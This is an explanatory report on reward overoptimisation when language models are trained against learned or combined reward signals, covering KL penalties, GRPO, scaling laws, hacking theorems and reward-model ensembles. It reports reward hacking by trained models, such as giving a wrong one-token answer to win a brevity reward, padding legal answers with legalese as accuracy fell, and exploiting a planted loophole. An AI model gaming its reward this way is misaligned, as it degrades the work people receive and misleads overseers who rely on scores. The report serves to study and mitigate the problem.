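# Overoptimisation in training on several reward models

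## How a model is trained on learned rewards, and what overoptimisation is

Overoptimisation means training an AI model on a score past the point where the quality that the score is meant to measure starts to fall. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small language model both for correct answers and for answers under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). After training, the model answered an arithmetic question in eight tokens, giving only "1", which was wrong. The same model trained only on correctness worked through the question and reached the right answer, 4.

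Developers cannot write a formula for a good summary or a helpful reply, so they collect people's judgements, train a second model to predict them, and train the first model on the predictions. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. For some tasks, a rule can replace the second model. For example, a program can compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run tests on a piece of code. In both cases, training maximises a proxy reward, a number that stands in for the quality developers want. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises that number through behaviour that makes its work worse.

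### From comparisons to a score

A reward model takes in text and outputs a score, and it is usually trained on comparisons between texts. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed hired labellers Reddit posts with two summaries of each, asked which summary was better, and collected 64,832 comparisons. They then took a language model, added an output that gives a single number instead of a next word, and trained it to predict the labellers' choices.

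The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each choice. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B, and the correction to the model is larger in the second case.

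The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the result. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

A reward model also learns any biases in its training data. People disagree about which summaries are better. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The reward model also favoured longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary with an edit that also shortened it, people preferred the new version in 76.4% of cases, but a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters did so in only 62.6%. This bias is a modest flaw when the reward model only ranks finished summaries, but it becomes a bigger one when a second model is trained to raise the score, because that model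 can easily write more.

### Training the policy, and the KL penalty

That second model is the policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of those that scored well. Stiennon and colleagues did not use the raw score. They trained on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

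where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy in training, π₀ the model it started from, and β a number that the developer sets. Say β is 0.05 and the policy now produces some response twenty times as often as the original model did. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the response loses 0.15 points. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two models, a measure of how far training has moved the policy. Its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat.

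Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the exact solution of the problem, which shows how much β matters. The ideal policy multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. If two responses were equally likely at first and differ by one point in score, the higher-scoring one becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1.

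Best-of-n sampling is a cruder way of using a reward model and needs no training. It draws n responses from the original model and keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the original model can be calculated as log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing among 1,000 responses gives a divergence of about 6 nats.

### GRPO: scores relative to a group

Reinforcement learning needs to know whether a response did better or worse than expected. Older methods estimate the expectation with an extra network about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, and much of the recent work on several rewards builds on it. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response receives an advantage:

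advantage = (its score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose four responses score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.255, so the advantages are +1.57, 0, −0.39 and −1.18. The update makes the first response more likely, leaves the second roughly alone, and makes the other two less likely, the last one most of all. (*DeepSeekMath* itself drew 64 responses per question.)

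Two properties of this formula matter later. If all the responses in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. The formula also discards the overall size of the gaps between scores, so scores of 0.09, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02 give exactly the same advantages as the ones above. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, report an example from their training code. They had added a consistency bonus that, in practice, doubled every correct score within a group, and dividing by the standard deviation cancelled it. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

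*DeepSeekMath* kept a KL term with a coefficient of 0.04 but moved it from the reward into the training objective. Many later recipes have dropped the term. *AgentMath* (2025) leaves it out to encourage exploration, following an earlier recipe, DAPO. Dropping the term is easier to defend when a checker compares answers with known solutions than when a learned model provides the score, because the learned model's reliability depends on the policy staying near familiar text. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) switches off the KL terms even though a judge model supplies the reward.

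### Measuring where quality turns

Stiennon and colleagues had already trained policies against an early reward model, using penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse even though the predicted preference for them stayed high. With the heaviest optimisation, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

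Fitting a curve to this takes a great many labels, which are expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by replacing human labellers with an existing reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used the labels to train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model. In this report's terms, the gold model is a reference judge, because it measures the quality of the policy's responses but does not supply the score on which the policy trains.

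They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and set the starting policy's gold score to zero. Two formulas fitted the average gold score:

best-of-n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The coefficient a determines the early gain, and b determines how quickly it declines. Both depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/2b. With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which means choosing among about 150 responses. The gain would vanish at d = 4, which would take some 24 million responses. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance, while the best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice its peak distance.

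These formulas were fitted to data, not derived from theory, but the best-of-n formula held beyond the data used to choose it. The team chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The averages hide a lot of noise, as the paper's example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" shows. Among ten responses, the small reward model picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among a hundred, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose again to 0.55.

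Results improved smoothly with the size of the reward model. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a could stay the same for every size while b shrank, so a larger reward model mostly postpones the decline. More preference data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. The size of the policy made little difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it was better to begin with, and it peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tried only those two policy sizes.

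Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to the policy producing text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where patterns from that data no longer hold. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, the reward model also gives an absurdly long answer a high score. Their reason is that simple noise in the proxy would not make the gold score fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting hard on the proxy would select partly for luck, but the gold score would still rise. If noise and true quality varied equally, it would rise by half of each apparent gain.

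Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty raised the proxy score obtainable at a given divergence but had no measurable effect on the gold score at that divergence. Its effect was the same as stopping training early. They warned that this result might depend heavily on training settings. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead says that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL distance but requires more training steps.

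### What later work confirmed and revised

The same rise and fall has been found in set-ups very different from the original. Rafailov and colleagues studied methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and used the language model GPT-4 as the judge. Quality again rose and then fell, and in the runs with the loosest limits it often peaked after only a quarter of the data. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the data do not show that the logarithmic form is the right one. For best-of-n and similar sampling methods, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions,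 the expected true reward has a single turning point, so once it starts to fall, further selection on the proxy does not raise it again.

Gao and colleagues also calculated that, under their assumptions, if developers keep collecting fresh judgements and refitting the reward model, the final quality should grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, cites later experiments with similar results: repeated rounds slow overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

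In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a law for the role of data, which Gao and colleagues had left unclear. They model the task as picking the best of many random draws with the help of M noisy comparisons and a KL budget of K. They prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or K, so the budget should grow with log M. Over the range they tested, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, log M rises from 6.4 to 12.6, so five hundred times the data justifies about twice the divergence. Their experiments, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, fit the law closely. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fits nearly as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for its exact form. They tested selection and reweighting of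 sampled responses, but have not yet tested trained policies.

Raychev and colleagues trained policies to write stories. Their reward models, or judges, were language models that wrote out a verdict on two responses, and the gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model fitted to Reddit votes. Bigger judges produced better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy, which agrees with Gao and colleagues. But a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor guide to how good a policy it would train. Judges that reasoned before the verdict were more accurate at every size, yet in seven of eight matched settings the judges that answered immediately trained the better policy. One reasoning judge was more useful at 79.2% accuracy than after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%. The loosest KL setting they tried gave the highest gold rating, so a tight limit can do more harm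 than good.

This result may be unreliable because the gold judge also answers immediately and belongs to the same model family as the other judges, so it may have similar preferences. When the team used a different judge for 80 comparisons, the policies trained with the quick judges won 42, which is close to chance.

KL divergence may also be an unreliable measure of overoptimisation. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a GRPO run on legal reasoning in which the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between training steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL at step 45 was 0.007. This figure is not directly comparable with those of Gao and colleagues, because GRPO averages its KL term over tokens and they measured whole responses. Three checkpoints are also limited evidence of a trend. By the end of the run, though, accuracy on a larger set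 of 320 questions had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the answers were longer, with more citations and legalese. Gao and colleagues had anticipated that a small, targeted change to a policy could greatly alter its behaviour.

### Several rewards at once

The description so far assumes one score, but developers now often use several because no single signal covers everything they want. For example, a checker that confirms a final answer doesn't measure whether the explanation rambles. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains agents to research a question and write a report. A judge model scores each report against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and separate rewards cover format, citation quality and tool use. The rubric score gets the largest weight because it carries the main signal about content. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* combines its judge's reward with a length penalty,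 which is zero up to 4,096 tokens and then rises steadily to half a point at 8,192. The main score in such a pipeline is called the primary reward, and the others are auxiliary rewards. An ensemble, by contrast, is a set of reward models that all score the same quality. However, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), every extra component gives the policy something new to exploit.

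The notation is short. Call each separate score a reward dimension, and suppose there are K of them (K counts rewards from here on, and no longer stands for a KL budget). A response y to a prompt x then has a reward profile

(R₁(x, y), R₂(x, y), …, R_K(x, y))

and an aggregation rule f turns the profile into the single number that training needs. The most familiar rule is the weighted sum, w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_K R_K, with weights that the developer picks. The true reward, written R*, is what the developer actually cares about, and training never sees it. The combined score is thus a proxy reward like any other, and it can come apart from R* in three ways.

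One of the rewards may be wrong. For example, the summarisation reward model that scores longer summaries higher is meant to measure quality, but it partly measures word count. Reweighting the rewards can limit the damage, but fixing the problem requires correcting that reward.

A quality that matters may also be missing from the list. In the story-writing experiment, Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of the best outputs from one highly rated policy opened with the same line. None of the rewards measured variety from one story to the next. A judge that compares two stories at a time could be right about every pair and still not detect this repetition.

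In the remaining case, every reward is sound but the rule combines them badly. The opening example belongs here, since a token count is hard to get wrong and the checker had the right answer. Suppose a response gets one point for being right and one for being short, the rule adds the points, and a group contains four responses: right and long, wrong and short, right and short, and wrong and long. The sums are 1, 1, 2 and 0, and the GRPO advantages are 0, 0, +1.41 and −1.41. The long right answer and the short wrong one get the same advantage. If the policy can always be brief but is right only some of the time, brevity is the more reliable way to earn a point.

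A developer who logs the score from each reward can often tell these cases apart. When the rewards are sound but combine badly, one score drops while the total rises. When a reward is wrong, its score rises but the property it is meant to measure does not improve, and the developer needs a reference judge to notice this. When no reward measures a quality, the logged scores don't show that it is missing.

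Li and colleagues formally define this failure of the combined score, which they call multi-reward hacking. It occurs when, for every policy that maximises the combined score, some other policy has a lower combined score and a higher true reward, R*. The definition therefore depends entirely on R*. A developer who really did value a short answer as much as a correct one would have little reason to object to the bare answer "1".

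## What theory predicts when rewards are incomplete, mistaken or correlated

Four theoretical results describe when a combined reward can rise while the responses get worse. Their assumptions differ, and some fit language-model training better than others.

### Qualities that the rewards leave out

Suppose three qualities of a response share nine units of effort. Call the amounts a, b and c, and let true utility be √a + √b + √c, so that each further unit of a quality adds less than the one before. The proxy reward counts only √a + √b, so training moves effort out of c:

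| Effort (a, b, c) | Proxy reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 5) | 2.83 | 5.06 |
| (3, 3, 3) | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| (4, 4, 1) | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| (4.5, 4.5, 0) | 4.24 | 4.24 |

The proxy rises at every step. Utility rises at first because a and b started with too little, but then it falls. Most of the loss comes from removing the last unit of c.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version. They assume that utility increases with every attribute, the proxy increases with every attribute it includes, and all attributes draw on a shared resource. If optimisation settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If any of c were left, moving a little of it to a would raise the proxy further. The loss can be arbitrarily large when returns diminish and an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the table, c stops at zero, which limits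 the damage. The paper also models a content recommendation system whose designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, variety and community well-being. Utility eventually fell below its starting value whichever two of these the proxy included.

Adding a reward for the missing quality helps only if that reward has enough weight. If the proxy is √a + √b + ½√c, its maximum is at (4, 4, 1), where utility is still lower than at the start. Wang and Huang (2026) apply the same reasoning to AI evaluation in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They prove that an agent with limited effort puts too little into the qualities its evaluation doesn't cover, building on a 1991 economics result about workers who neglect tasks their employer finds hard to measure.

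Only the proportions between weights matter, so their further claim that a covered quality gets too much effort whenever its weight exceeds its true value isn't always true. Suppose the true weights in the nine-unit example are all 1, but the agent acts on weights of 1.1, 5.5 and 0.5. The first quality then gets about 0.34 units instead of 3, although its weight is too high. Raising the weight of one reward can therefore leave too little effort for another quality whose own weight hasn't changed.

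Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If a fixed share of pairs can each fail in a distinct way, and spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities that evaluation covers falls towards zero. This prediction may be too pessimistic, since one test of the final result can catch errors from many pairs at once.

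The shared budget describes some language-model training fairly well. In an answer capped at 200 tokens, every caveat leaves less space for the working. But training can also make a model more capable, so accuracy and clarity may improve together, at least until the easy gains run out. The theorem also describes optimisation that runs to its end, and developers usually stop sooner. In their survey, Wang and colleagues hypothesise a looser version that needs no fixed budget. They suggest that scoring compresses many features into a few numbers, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score, and training favours whichever is easier to produce.

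Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The optimiser could hold the omitted attributes constant, which is hard when nobody has a list of them, or the developer could revise the proxy as training proceeds. Revision can help because the same set of rewards can be right early in training and wrong later. In the table, an extra unit of a or b is worth more than a unit of c until the allocation reaches (3, 3, 3), so leaving c out does no harm before then.

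### Why nearly every proxy can be hacked

A proxy can also fail without a budget. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected value of one and lowers that of the other. In their example, the owner of a cleaning robot values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A proxy that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the opposite, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, and the robot must either clean a room or leave it, the pair is not hackable.

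The reversal returns once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, earns 0.5 from the proxy, and the owner also values it at 0.5. Cleaning only the kitchen, every day, earns nothing from the proxy, but the owner values it at 1.

Language models sample their responses at random during training, so the same thing happens even when a proxy ranks every response correctly. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and proxy rewards of 0, 0.5 and 2. A policy that always gives B has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0.5. A policy that gives A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time averages 0.8 on both, so switching to it from B raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

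Skalse and colleagues prove that conflict between two rewards is nearly unavoidable. If the policy is free to vary all its probabilities slightly, two rewards that never conflict must rank every policy identically, unless one of them is constant. This is because a policy's expected reward is an average of scores, weighted by its probabilities, so each reward has one direction in which changing the probabilities raises it fastest. If two rewards have different directions, some small change raises one and lowers the other. Such conflicts remain even among policies close to the proxy's maximum, and under a KL limit, which still leaves room to vary every probability.

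The theorem also applies when each reward is accurate but the rewards are combined badly. Suppose true quality is 0.7 × correctness + 0.3 × brevity, and the developer measures both exactly but weights them equally. A change that lowers correctness by 0.3 points and raises brevity by 0.4 points then raises the training reward by 0.05 and lowers true quality by 0.09.

Skalse and colleagues found an exception for finite sets of policies, where a proxy can differ from the true reward and still never conflict with it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem's conditions. The original allowed a set of just two policies, but a proxy that distinguishes between two policies must either rank them as the true reward does or reverse that ranking. The exception is of little use for language models because their probabilities vary continuously.

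Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. A pair counts as hackable if a single reversal exists, even between policies that training would never reach. The theorem rules out proxies that are safe under every possible change of policy, but it does not estimate how often training goes wrong.

### Correlation with true quality

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a definition closer to practice. It starts from a reference policy, such as the language model before reinforcement learning. A reward function is a proxy if its scores correlate positively with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys when cars behave like human drivers. But when automated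 cars were trained to maximise average speed, they learned to block the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic fast and left other drivers stuck.

This definition is narrower than the usual meaning of overoptimisation. In the earlier best-of-n example, quality peaked at d = 2 and returned to its starting level at d = 4. Between those points, more optimisation lowers quality, but Laidlaw and colleagues would not yet call it hacking.

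They also prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward. Let r be the correlation under the reference policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the same policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of π/π₀ − 1 over the new policy's responses. The derivation starts by writing the proxy as r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. A policy at divergence χ² can raise any quantity, including the remainder, by at most √χ² standard deviations. Subtracting the remainder's largest possible contribution from the proxy gain leaves the part that must come from true quality.

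With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the subtracted term is 0.6, so a proxy gain of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25, but a proxy gain of 0.5 doesn't guarantee any. With r = 0.5, the term rises to 0.87, and neither proxy gain guarantees a true gain. Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training objective, the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so the penalty grows as the correlation weakens.

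The chi-squared penalty differs from KL mainly in penalising a policy more heavily for making rare responses common. If training raises the probability of one response from 0.1% to 10%, the KL divergence is only 0.37 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is 9.8. Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties on a language model, with a larger reward model as the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The best KL setting reached 16.81 and the best chi-squared setting 16.94. That gap of 0.13 is smaller than the 0.27 by which the KL runs varied between random seeds, so the evidence for having some penalty is much stronger than the evidence for preferring chi-squared.

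Whether the penalty applied to actions or to situations mattered more in their simulations of long tasks. When a policy controlled a diabetic patient's insulin, small changes in each dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising changes in individual actions did not improve on the reference policy, but penalising changes in the situations the policy reached did. The two penalties are equivalent for a model that writes a single response, but not for an agent that takes many steps.

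The bound is conservative. If scores are normally distributed and r is 0.8, it guarantees a gain of just under 0.4 standard deviations from picking the best of 10 responses, but no gain from picking the best of 1,000, even though doing so may still improve true quality. The developer also has to estimate r, which requires judgements of true quality.

The correlation r is between a reward and true quality. Two rewards can correlate highly with each other simply because they share a bias, for example towards long answers. Suppose four rewards each have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. If their errors are independent, the rewards correlate at 0.25 with each other, and their average has a correlation of 0.76 with quality. If they correlate at 0.9 with each other, the average reaches only 0.52, so the other three add almost nothing. Adding an irrelevant reward can lower the correlation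 with quality. If a reward has a correlation of 0.6 with quality, averaging it with an equally variable reward that is unrelated to both it and quality lowers the correlation to 0.42.

Later work has tried to strengthen the approach. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the policy to do well under the worst reward consistent with a given correlation, and reports better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm in several environments. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct the proxy until the policy that maximises it does at least as well as the reference policy.

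### Extreme scores, and why a sum inherits them

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) In this model, whether a KL penalty can protect quality depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

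Suppose the chance of a score above t under the starting policy is 1/t³. Moving 1% of the policy's probability onto scores above 100 would raise the average score by about 1.5 points, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the starting policy. Moving 0.01% onto scores above 10,000 would raise the average by the same amount, with a divergence of less than 0.002 nats. The divergence approaches zero as the scores become rarer and more extreme, so a policy can have an enormous average reward while almost all its responses stay the same. If the chance of a score above t is instead e^(−t), the same two moves each raise the average by one point, with divergences of 0.94 and 1.00 nats, so a KL penalty still limits such moves.

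Kwa and colleagues prove that, when error is heavy-tailed and quality is light-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality. They don't prove that training finds these policies, and they think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises expected quality without limit.

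A sum of rewards inherits the heaviest tail among its parts. Let H be a heavy-tailed reward multiplied by its weight, and L the weighted sum of the others. The total exceeds t whenever H exceeds 2t and L is no lower than −t, so

P(H + L > t) ≥ P(H > 2t) − P(L < −t)

If the other rewards have light tails, the last term shrinks exponentially but the one before it does not, so the total is heavy-tailed regardless of how the rewards are correlated. Conversely, if K rewards add up to more than t, at least one must contribute more than t/K, so a sum of light-tailed rewards has a light tail.

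Reducing a reward's weight delays the problem but doesn't remove it. With a weight of only 0.1, the reward with the 1/t³ tail still contributes more than 10 points once in a million responses, whereas a standard normal reward with full weight does so about once in 10²³. The most extreme totals therefore come almost entirely from that one reward, however many rewards the developer has added. Capping each reward before adding them removes the tail, but Kwa and colleagues warn that capping can misstate the goal when real outcomes are heavy-tailed, as in stock trading.

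They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores on ordinary generated text looked roughly normal, and one test on random tokens was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring inputs found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. This input was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so more extreme scores may exist.

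*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence penalty limits how far a heavy-tailed proxy can rise. Rényi divergence is a family that includes KL at order 1 and log(1 + χ²) at order 2. At order 2, the best policy multiplies each response's probability by the amount its reward exceeds some threshold, and gives zero probability to responses below it. This reweighting is linear in the reward, whereas a KL penalty produces an exponential one. If two responses exceed the threshold by 10 points and 1 point, the first response's multiplier is 10 times the second's. Under KL with β = 1, it is about 8,100 times the second's.

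To test this, they made the rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping the sign, which preserves the ranking of responses. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these rewards with GRPO. Under the KL penalty, the reference judge's score rose and then collapsed, while under higher-order penalties it tracked the proxy more closely. The theorem limits only the rise in the proxy, so a policy could still get worse within that limit. Zhang and colleagues also found that common reward models have light tails on ordinary prompts, so the experiment shows what would happen with extreme scores but doesn't establish that such scores are common.

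### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues' theorem predicts no overoptimisation if reward models have light tails, yet Gao and colleagues found it. The theorem assumes that errors in the reward are independent of a response's true quality, and Kwa and colleagues think this assumption fails. Features that earn undeserved reward, such as padding or false confidence, may themselves make a response worse.

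Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Quality follows a standard normal distribution, and errors occur only when quality is between −1 and 1. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors, because these are far more common than exceptional responses. As selection gets stricter, average quality tends to 1, not to zero as the paper states, because a response with quality near 1 needs a slightly smaller error to reach the same score. Their main point still holds, because average quality stops improving however high the score goes.

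*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) works out two cases in which quality and error may be dependent. In one, they are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among responses that score above a high threshold m, average quality is about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). If quality varies more than error, this is always positive and quality keeps rising. If error varies more, it can be negative. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, average quality is −0.25m. In such cases the proxy correlates negatively with quality from the start. Joint normality therefore allows a steady rise or a steady fall in quality, but cannot produce the rise followed by a fall that Gao and colleagues measured. That pattern requires the relationship between reward and quality to change as the policy changes.

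In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case, the error has a power-law tail and large errors tend to go with low quality. Selecting on the proxy then drives quality to its minimum of zero, whereas in Kwa and colleagues' independent case quality only fails to improve. Quality also falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so tail weight alone is a poor guide to the danger. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave combining several proxies for future work.

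A recent experiment shows that dependence can do damage quickly, even without extreme scores. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems with a deliberate loophole, using a weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.001). The proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. When they restricted updates to the main directions of change from a short period of training on clean data, the true reward was still above 0.5 after two passes. This method needs clean examples of the task, and they describe the study as preliminary.

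## Choosing the reward signals and measuring how much they overlap

Training can degrade any quality that no reward measures, but every added reward gives the policy another score to exploit. One way to choose rewards is to imagine bad responses that would score well on the rewards chosen so far. If the only reward is for a correct final answer, a response could reach that answer through invalid steps or include ten pages of unnecessary text. Each example suggests either a new reward or a fix to an existing one. A candidate is worth adding if its scores are reliable, differ between responses to the same prompt, and contain information that the other rewards lack.

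The meaning of overlap between rewards depends on whether they measure the same quality. The members of an ensemble, such as five reward models that all predict which summary people prefer, should agree, and when they don't, at least one is wrong. Scores for correctness and brevity measure different qualities, so a gap between them may just mean that a response is correct and long. Averaging can cancel errors in an ensemble, but when applied to correctness and brevity it determines how much of one makes up for a loss in the other.

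### Correlated scores and correlated errors

Suppose two rewards correlate at 0.9. If each is the sum of true quality and a small independent error, with variances of 9 and 1, each reward has a correlation of 0.95 with quality. But suppose each is instead the sum of quality, a length bonus unrelated to quality and a small independent error, with variances of 1, 8 and 1. The rewards still correlate at 0.9, because quality and the length bonus are common to both and make up nine tenths of each reward's variance, but each reward has a correlation of only 0.32 with quality.

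The two cases differ in the correlation between the rewards' errors, which is zero in the first and 0.89 in the second. To estimate this correlation, a developer can have a reference judge score a sample of responses, predict each reward from the judge's scores, and correlate the residuals. This method fails if the judge also favours long answers, because the shared bias is then counted as quality. An easier test is to measure the correlation between the rewards only among responses of similar length. In the example, it would stay at 0.9 in the first case and fall to 0.5 in the second.

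Averaging helps little when errors are correlated, as the earlier example of four rewards showed. If k models have the same error variance and their errors correlate at ρ, the average has an error variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

times that of a single model. If the errors correlate at 0.89, five models cut the variance only to 91%, and a thousand models would cut it to 89%.

### Ensembles, and the errors their members share

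Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues with five reward models instead of one. The five learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the last layer and the order of the examples. The team compared three ways of combining the scores:

- the mean
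- the lowest score (worst-case optimisation)
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the five scores (uncertainty-weighted optimisation)

Suppose the five models give response A scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all give response B 2.5. The mean for A is 3, so averaging picks A because of one outlier. A's lowest score is 2. Its variance is 4, so its uncertainty-weighted score is 1 when λ is 0.5. B scores 2.5 under both of these cautious methods, so both pick B.

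Coste and colleagues also ran the experiment with a quarter of the training labels flipped, to imitate disagreement between human labellers. They chose among up to 12,500 responses per prompt, using reward models of 44 million parameters. The ensembles raised the final gold score over that of a typical single model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Averaging still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, but the cautious methods did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods needed a small KL penalty (0.01) to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which held back the policy's improvement.

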